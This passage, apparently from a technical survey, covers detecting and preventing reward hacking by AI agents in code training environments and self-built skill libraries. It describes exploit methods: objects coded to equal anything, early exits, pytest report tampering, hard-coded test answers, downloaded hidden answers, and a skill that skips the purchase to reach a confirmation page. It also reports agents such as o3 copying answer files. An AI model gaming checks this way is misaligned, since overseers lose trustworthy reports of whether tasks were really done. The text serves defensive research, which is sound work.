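Engineers can also leave the environment alone and grade the result twice. Hu and colleagues did this with the criterion mentioned earlier. A program, s, counted as an exploit on the test cases C only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak grader and failed the strict one:

D(s) ≠ ∅, E_leaky(s, C) = 1 and E_strict(s, C) = 0

D(s) is the set of known tricks that a detector finds in the program. E_leaky is the weak grader, which runs the tests with pytest, and E_strict is the stricter grader.

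The strict grader loads the program in a separate process instead of running pytest, calls the required function on the same test inputs and compares the results with the expected answers as text. A program that exits early returns no answer. An object that is coded to equal everything no longer matches once the grader converts it to text. A settings file that changes pytest's report has no effect because the grader doesn't load it.

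Each condition rules out a different mistake, as the possible combinations show:

| Known trick found | Weak grader | Strict grader | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pass | Fail | The program exploits the weak grader |
| Yes | Pass | Pass | The solution works, and the trick never ran or wasn't needed |
| Yes | Fail | Fail | The trick didn't work |
| No | Pass | Fail | A new exploit, or an honest program that the strict grader wrongly rejects |
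| No | Pass | Pass | A correct solution, or an exploit that fools both graders |

Without the detector, every program in the fourth row would count as an exploit, including a correct one that failed for an unrelated reason. Leaving those programs out makes sense in a study of three known tricks, where a false alarm would distort the results. But a team checking a skill library should probably examine them first, since an unfamiliar exploit would appear among them.

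The last row doesn't show a more serious problem, which is that a program that stores the expected answers passes both graders because they use the same test inputs. During the training of Hu and colleagues' Qwen models, most of the programs that passed the strict grader had hard-coded the test cases. The strict grader was better protected against tampering than the weak one, but its tests gave no more information about whether a program solved the problem.

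*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) uses new inputs to compare each software patch that passes the tests with the reference patch. Claude Opus 5.5 writes a short script that runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the researchers compare the two patches' results. They first run the reference patch twice and discard any input that gives different results across the two runs.

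If the agent's patch passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference solution, this suggests that the tests accepted a wrong patch. The difference is weaker evidence if it occurs only on inputs that the bug report doesn't mention, where more than one behaviour may be acceptable. The comparison also can't detect copying, because a patch copied from the version history would match the reference on every input. And the comparison needs a reference solution, which an agent that invents its own tasks usually doesn't have.

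### Changing names and keeping the structure

Ideally, the change would never break a genuine solution. Helff and colleagues come close to this with the logic puzzles described earlier, where a rule about red cars still works after the trains are renamed but a list of train names does not. They check the same answer against both versions of a puzzle.

They call an answer a shortcut if it is correct for the original puzzle, T, but wrong for the renamed puzzle, T^Φ, where Φ gives each object exactly one new name and nothing else changes. A correct general rule can't fail because of the renaming. This removes the ambiguity that arises when a skill fails on a redesigned website, where the failure could reflect either brittleness or exploitation.

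The test also detects shortcuts that look like general rules. GPT-5 once answered that a train goes east if it has the car named car0_1 or any of several other named cars. This answer just lists the examples, so renaming the cars breaks it.

Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts across all models in the ten easiest puzzle levels and 458 in the ten hardest. For GPT-5 mini, the number rose from 0 to 32 to 84 as they increased its reasoning effort. They also trained two copies of one model, one with the ordinary checker and one with a checker that renamed the objects. Only the copy trained with the ordinary checker learned to use shortcuts. The renaming test can therefore grade practice as well as check a skill later, at least for puzzles of this kind.

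Engineers could test the skills in a library by changing product numbers, file names and user accounts, which a legitimate skill should read from the task. This would expose stored answers, but not a general trick such as submitting a negative number to a checker that accepts all negative numbers. A small change can also miss stored answers if the exploit doesn't depend on the details that changed. The fake C compiler that Zarov and colleagues found still worked when the test programs had new names and spacing, and failed only after deeper changes.

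### Diagnosing the web-shop skill

These tests produce very different results for the one-line `place_order`. The table compares it with the original skill, which fills in the checkout form, and the overfitted skill, which always clicks the third search result. The original skill fails about one purchase in ten regardless of the test, and the table ignores those failures.

| Change | One-line skill | Third-result skill | Original skill |
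|---|---|---|---|
| New products, same grader | Passes | Passes, because the grader doesn't check the product | Passes |
| New page layout, same grader | Passes if the confirmation page keeps its address | May fail | May fail |
| Pop-up during the purchase | Passes, because it clicks nothing | May fail | May fail |
| Confirmation page moved, grader updated | Fails | Passes | Passes if it recognises the page by its content |
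| Confirmation page refuses to load without an order | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Grader checks the order records, kettles only | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Grader checks the order records, new products | Fails | Fails | Passes |

A team that ran only the first three tests would conclude that the one-line skill was the most robust of the three. It handles any product and isn't affected by pop-ups or moved buttons, because it skips every step that could go wrong. The original skill would look worse because it performs those steps.

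Moving the confirmation page makes the one-line skill fail, but this is weak evidence by itself because a legitimate skill that uses a saved page address could fail in the same way. The skill also fails when the page won't load without an order, which is much stronger evidence because the live shop has the same rule. The order records are conclusive, and they also meet Hu and colleagues' criterion if the engineers add a detector for skills that open the confirmation page directly.

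The last test is the only one that the original skill passes and the other two skills fail, because it changes both the products and the grader. With the original grader, even the overfitted skill passes on new products, because that grader doesn't detect when a customer who wanted a lamp got a kettle.

If a skill always relies on the exploit, checking the order records can reveal it in very few runs. Assuming that its failures are independent, the original skill would fail three purchases in a row only about once in a thousand tries. Three missing orders are therefore strong evidence that something is wrong, and if all three runs still ended on a confirmation page, the skill is reaching that page without placing an order.

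A skill that takes the shortcut only occasionally is harder to catch. If it takes it on one purchase in ten, the engineers need 29 test purchases for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would also have to compare the two graders' results for each purchase. A missing order alone could be an ordinary failure, but ordinary failures would rarely end on the confirmation page.

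## Checks on what enters a skill library and what stays in it

Rerunning a saved skill under changed conditions works well when an engineer already suspects that skill. A library that changes after every round of practice also needs automatic checks before the system saves a skill and while agents use it.

Researchers who build such checks often start from the results of the SkillsBench benchmark. Skills that agents wrote for themselves gave no average gain on it, while skills written by people raised the average pass rate by 16.2 percentage points.

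The missing gain is not evidence that agents save exploits, because in the self-written condition the agent writes its one to five skill documents before it attempts the task. No success signal from practice has favoured one procedure over another. The result does show that a model gains little from writing down what it already knows. Human authors can add knowledge that the model lacks, which is a likely reason their skills help.

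Whether there is a gain also depends on the model. *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with two models, and *CoEvoSkills* reports it for one of them. The table gives success rates on SkillsBench. Because the set-ups differ, comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across columns.

| Skills | CoEvoSkills, Opus 4.6 | OpenSkill, Opus 4.6 | OpenSkill, GPT-5.2 |
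|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Self-written in one pass | 32.0% | 23.9% | 32.2% |
| Self-written and revised with Anthropic's Skill-Creator | 34.1% | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| Written by people | 53.5% | 44.5% | 44.8% |
| The paper's own system | 71.1% | 43.6% | 42.1% |

In the Skill-Creator baseline, an agent tests its own drafts. This baseline gained 3.5 to 9.2 points, much less than the human-written skills did. The systems in the last row use a separate verifier instead.

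### Tests from a separate verifier

For each task, CoEvoSkills works like this:

1. A generator model reads the instructions and some background documents, writes a skill and runs it.
2. A verifier reads the instructions, the input data and the output, and writes tests for the output. It is a separate session of the same model, and it can't see the skill or the generator's reasoning.
3. If the output fails a test, the verifier explains the likely cause and the generator revises the skill. The tests stay the same during these repairs.
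4. If the output passes every test, the system runs the skill again in a fresh environment and applies the benchmark's hidden tests. The generator learns only whether it passed.
5. If it failed, the verifier writes stricter tests and the loop continues.

Step 4 makes the system depend on known answers. It can consult the hidden tests up to five times per task, and if no version passes, it keeps the one that scored highest on them. The final evaluation uses the same tasks and tests. The 71.1% therefore measures performance on tasks the system had already practiced, and comparing it with the score for human-written skills is unfair because the experiment did not use test feedback to improve those skills. A skill that exploited a weakness in the hidden tests would also have counted as a success.

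The verifier still seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers removed it and gave the generator only the pass-or-fail result from the hidden tests, the score was 41.1%, compared with 42.4% for an agent that just read the background documents. Both figures come from single runs. The paper doesn't include the experiment that would be most informative about unverified practice, which is to keep the verifier and remove the hidden tests.

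In one published example, a skill had to find a planet's orbital period to five decimal places from measurements of a star's brightness. It passed all 15 of the verifier's tests but failed one of the four hidden tests, because the verifier accepted any period within 1% of its own estimate. The skill and the verifier also used the same method to find the period, so a flaw in that method could have affected both.

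The generator later switched to a more accurate method. The verifier still used the old method and rejected the more accurate answer because the two estimates differed by 0.00002 days.

The verifier's errors are only partly independent of the agent's. A separate session can't inherit a mistake from reasoning it never saw, but it can still make the same mistake because it is the same model reading the same documents. In the web shop, it would receive a request for a kettle and a page confirming an order. It might require an order number, or it might accept the page as the original grader did.

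OpenSkill checks skills against published information. Before writing a skill, the system searches documentation, code repositories and papers for knowledge about the task. It also collects facts that could serve as checks, such as the number of rows in a public dataset or the output format that a library's manual specifies. An isolated verifier session turns these facts into tests, and the agent revises the skill for up to three rounds. If a failure seems to come from missing knowledge, the system searches again. It filters the benchmark's name out of its searches to avoid finding the answers.

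The hidden tests are used only in the final evaluation, so the gains of 18.1 and 17.1 points over an agent without skills are much cleaner evidence that tests written by a model can improve skills than the 71.1% is. Yan and colleagues also report that their tests covered 88.9% of what the hidden tests were meant to check. But a test can cover the right quantity and still be inaccurate, as in the planet example, where the verifier allowed too large an error.

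Published facts make these tests more independent of the agent, because a dataset's official row count doesn't change when the agent misunderstands the task. But a language model still chooses the facts and decides what follows from them. Searching also didn't help on manufacturing tasks, where every automated method scored zero with Opus 4.6, while human-written skills reached 46.7%.

Documentation could be quite useful against exploits because it describes how the real system should behave. If, according to the shop's manual, every purchase appears in the customer's order history, the verifier can test for that, and the one-line `place_order` will fail. But neither system would catch an agent that copied a finished solution, because both test only the result.

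### Evidence behind each skill

Another approach is to control which successes can lead to a skill. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial service from their company, Zep, that turns agents' trajectories into skills. The service stores the reported outcome of each attempt separately from the evidence for it. It rates the strength of that evidence by who submitted it and ignores any strength the sender claims.

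An agent can submit only self-reported verification. Independent verification can come from a person with permission, or from a tool or outside system, such as a test suite, that is on the customer's list of verifiers. Only independently verified successes can support a new skill. If two verifications of the same attempt conflict, the service doesn't automatically admit skills from that attempt.

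This rule would stop an agent from certifying its own success, which improves on loops that rely on the agent's summary. It would not stop the one-line `place_order`, because the engineers would naturally register their grader as a verifier, and the grader would confirm the purchase. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that the service authenticates the origin of a result but "does not prove that the result is true". They use "independent" to mean independent of the agent. A skill can meet that standard and still be unverified in the sense used here, because the check may be the same success signal that the agent practised against.

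The service also records where each skill came from. A model drafts the skill and cites the recorded events behind each claim. Ordinary code confirms that those events exist, and another model judges whether they support the claim. These citations are most useful after someone discovers an exploit, because a person can then delete the trajectory that contained it, which immediately makes every skill citing that trajectory unavailable.

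Once a skill is in use, its results change its position in search. The service multiplies how well the skill's description matches the request by a weight:

w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)

n is the number of separate successes that support the skill, t is the number of later uses with a verified outcome, and s is how many of those uses succeeded. The constant k sets the weight of the original evidence relative to later results.

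Suppose k is 4 and the one-line skill rests on a single success, so its weight starts at 0.5. An agent then uses it ten times. If the original grader checks those uses, all ten count as successes and the weight rises to 12/14, or 0.86. If they are checked against the shop's order records instead, all ten count as failures and the weight falls to 2/14, or 0.14. Even at 0.14, the skill stays in the library, and an agent could still load it if no other skill matches the request.

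Chalef and colleagues tested whether the skills are useful, but not whether the rules keep exploits out. On three benchmarks, skills drawn from a strong model's trajectories raised the pass rates of three weaker models in all 26 comparisons, by 4.5 to 18.8 points. The weaker models repeated tasks that the strong model had already attempted. The same benchmark checkers verified the strong model's attempts and scored the weaker models' attempts, so an exploit that fooled a checker would have looked like a useful skill.

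Verifying a trajectory also doesn't verify the skill written from it. In one pair of tasks, the correct rule was "liked and downloaded" for the first task and "liked or downloaded" for the second. The service kept only one of these rules, and agents with the skill did worse on those tasks in two of the comparisons. The service doesn't run a new skill before adding it to the library, although customers can require tests that they run themselves.

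*Audited Skill-Graph Self-Improvement for Agentic LLMs via Verifiable Rewards* (Huang and Huang, 2025) proposes a system that runs each skill before storing it. The system extracts a reusable procedure from a successful trajectory and states what must be true before and after the procedure runs. A separate verifier then replays the skill on held-out tasks and under controlled changes. The system adds skills that pass to a graph that records which ones can be combined.

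The system stores each skill's test results and logs, the version of the verifier, and hashes of the files. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a mismatch shows that the file has changed. Hashes can't show that the original test was weak. For example, the exploit passes with intact records if the stated result of `place_order` is "the confirmation page is open", but fails if the stated result is "the shop has a paid order for this product".

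If the library records which version of the verifier admitted each skill, engineers who repair the verifier could list every skill the old version admitted and replay only those.

Unlike Zep's service, the audited skill graph is still mostly a proposal. Huang and Huang provide a small prototype in which each task has an exact answer and each skill is a single tool call. They also outline a plan for evaluating the full system but report no measurements.

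### Records of what the agent did

An agent may get a correct result from a forbidden source. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Another solved the task from the records, and both received full marks.

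To tell such runs apart, BenchShield adds recording to the software that runs the agent and the grader. The records include what the agent could read or change, what it submitted, what the grader read and where the score came from. BenchShield compares these events with a model of a legitimate run, in which, for example, the agent never sees the hidden answers. Language models then review questions that the records alone can't settle, such as whether a downloaded file contained answers.

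Zheng and colleagues also collected 456 trajectories to study how reward hacking happens, and 314 of them (69%) contained it. Three people reviewed each label. The 69% figure is a poor guide to how often agents cheat because of how the researchers built the collection. They selected runs with complete records from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, and they deliberately included exploits that someone elicited as well as ones that occurred naturally. The 314 trajectories are about 1% of the original pool, but the researchers didn't label the runs they left out.

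Agents usually did legitimate work before trying an exploit. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the trajectory, and the median first success came at 76%. This is a problem for a skill editor, because the resulting skill could contain many sound steps and one exploit near the end, and so would look much more convincing than the one-line `place_order`.

SkillsBench was one of the three benchmarks, and 48 of its 55 trajectories in the collection contained reward hacking. The sample is too selective to estimate how often agents exploit SkillsBench tasks, but it shows that they can, so gains on the benchmark may come from reward hacking.

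To test BenchShield's verdicts, the researchers used reference solutions, honest agents working on flawed tasks, and replays of known exploits.

| Run | Clean | Task flawed, but no sign the agent used the flaw | Violation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest agent on a flawed task | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Known exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

Of the 126 definite verdicts, 121 (96%) were correct. A model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. The infrastructure records help, though new exploits may be harder to recognise than replays of known ones.

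By these figures, a skill library that accepts only runs with one of the first two verdicts would let in 2 of 60 exploits and keep 37 of 50 honest runs on flawed tasks. In the earlier invented example, hard tasks produced 30 honest successes and 50 exploits. This filter would leave about 22 honest successes and 1.7 exploits, cutting exploits from 62.5% of saved successes to about 7%. A library that accepted only clean runs would let in no exploits, but it would also exclude every honest run on a flawed task.

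Comparing the recorded events with the model takes under two minutes and needs no language model. With the full review, each run costs $5 to $10. That may be acceptable for a run that is about to become a skill, but expensive for every practice attempt. The tasks also have to run on the BenchFlow platform.

Zheng and colleagues also estimated that simply running the grader in a separate environment would have protected 82% to 95% of the affected task packages from four kinds of exploit: reading hidden information, tampering with the grader, adding undeclared files and faking the source of the score.

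None of the six isolation measures in the study helped when a grader marked a failure as a success or measured the wrong thing. The web shop's grader measures the wrong thing, so moving it to another machine would not fix it.

### Safer practice environments

Engineers can also take general precautions to reduce exploits before any reach the editor. Unlike the targeted repairs described earlier, these don't require a known exploit. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested four such precautions with 13 models on multi-step tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs.

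The ordinary version of the benchmark, like many public benchmarks, had some grading-related files in the agent's workspace. One task was to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. An agent running OpenAI's o3 noticed a file that already listed them and copied the list.

| Precaution | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomise file names or codes that pass between steps | 5.2% |
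| Verify each step, for example by recomputing its result | 4.4% |
| Remove files that the task doesn't need | 4.1% |
| Run the grader outside the agent's environment, with strict format checks and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each precaution blocked its share of exploits independently of the others, 1.3% of runs would still contain an exploit. The actual figure was lower, so the precautions seem to complement each other. Task success hardly changed, falling from 83.2% to 82.8%. This is a big advantage over filtering finished runs, which also discards legitimate work.

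Thaman identified exploits by applying fixed rules to the logs. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. The rules could still miss new kinds of exploit, so the true rates may be higher.

The same reduction in the invented example would cut the 50 exploits to about six, or 17% of saved successes. That may be optimistic for hard practice tasks. On harder versions of Thaman's tasks, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Sonnet's increase could be chance. Models newer than these may also find exploits that the four precautions don't cover.

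### Repairing and retiring skills

Some bad skills will get through any filter. Mao and colleagues propose SafeEvolve, a safeguard meant to repair new skills and remove stored ones that cause trouble. It works with existing methods for creating skills.

When one of these methods drafts a skill, a critic reads the draft and its history, gives it a risk score from 0 to 1 and marks any unsafe passages. A second component, the deleter, can cut those passages or narrow overly general rules, but it can't add text. The edited version replaces the draft only if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise the original draft enters the library with the critic's findings attached.

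On later tasks, SafeEvolve ranks skills by their estimated usefulness and their risk. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve marks every skill it retrieved for that task, including any that had nothing to do with the harm. It retires a skill that has too many marks, too high a risk or too little usefulness. When the library is full, it first removes the skill with the lowest usefulness minus risk.

Mao and colleagues tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw, one of the four agents in their benchmark of harmful skills. The rate of unsafe skill retrieval in a new session fell from 35.3% to 8.7%, and the rate of harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The share of harmless tasks completed during practice changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, but the agent completed less of its harmless work in the new session, because removing an unsafe step can also remove something a later task needs.

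The researchers therefore made a variant, SafeEvolve-UP, that tests each edited skill on a small set of harmless tasks. If an edit reduces the skill's usefulness too much, SafeEvolve-UP rejects the edit and quarantines the original skill, which it can restore later. The variant reduced harm by 16.0 points, to about 5.3%, and kept utility within 1.3 points of the unprotected system, which seems like a good tradeoff for most purposes.

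These results concern harmful skills that agents learned from malicious requests. Using SafeEvolve against exploits is a plausible extension, but the experiments didn't test it. Deletion should work well on some exploits, such as the purchase skill that tries the confirmation page first and fills in the form only if that fails. If the deleter cut the first step, the skill would always fill in the form. Deleting the exploit from the one-line skill, however, would remove the whole skill.

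Recognising exploits is probably harder than recognising harm. An instruction to send passwords to an outside address looks dangerous in almost any skill. An instruction to open a confirmation page looks harmless unless the critic knows that the page is supposed to follow a purchase.

The usefulness score could also protect an exploit. A skill that always satisfies the grader would score highly, so it would be among the last removed from a full library. If SafeEvolve-UP used the same grader to test a repair that removed the exploit, the repair would appear to reduce performance and the system could reject it. The exploit would go into quarantine, but someone might later restore it because of its high past scores. SafeEvolve would need an independent measure of success to avoid this.

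### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it is most likely to catch | What it costs | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from a separate session (CoEvoSkills) | Wrong or incomplete results | About four rounds of checking per task | The verifier's judgment and the hidden tests |
| Tests from published facts (OpenSkill) | Results that conflict with documentation | Searches and up to three rounds of revision | The documents and the model that interprets them |
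| Registered verifiers (Zep) | False reports of success by the agent | An outside verifier for every kind of task | The verifier's verdicts |
| Audited skill graph (proposal) | Skills that fail on replay, and altered evidence | Replaying every skill and storing the records | The verifier and the stated conditions |
| Run-time records (BenchShield) | Use of hidden answers and tampering with the grader | $5 to $10 per run with full review | The recording software and the reviewing models |
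| Safer environments (Thaman) | Common leaks and tampering | Engineering work on each environment | That the precautions cover the routes agents find |
| Repair and retirement (SafeEvolve) | Harmful steps in skills | Extra checks and some lost useful steps | The critic and the judge of later outcomes |

A team could combine several of these methods. In the invented example, precautions as effective as Thaman's would leave about six exploits, and a filter as accurate as BenchShield would reduce that number to about 0.2 while letting through 22 honest successes. Exploits would then make up less than 1% of what enters the library.

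That estimate assumes that the exploits the precautions miss are as easy to detect as the ones they prevent, which is doubtful. Both methods work best when an agent reads or changes something it shouldn't, and worst when the grader measures the wrong thing, as in the web shop.
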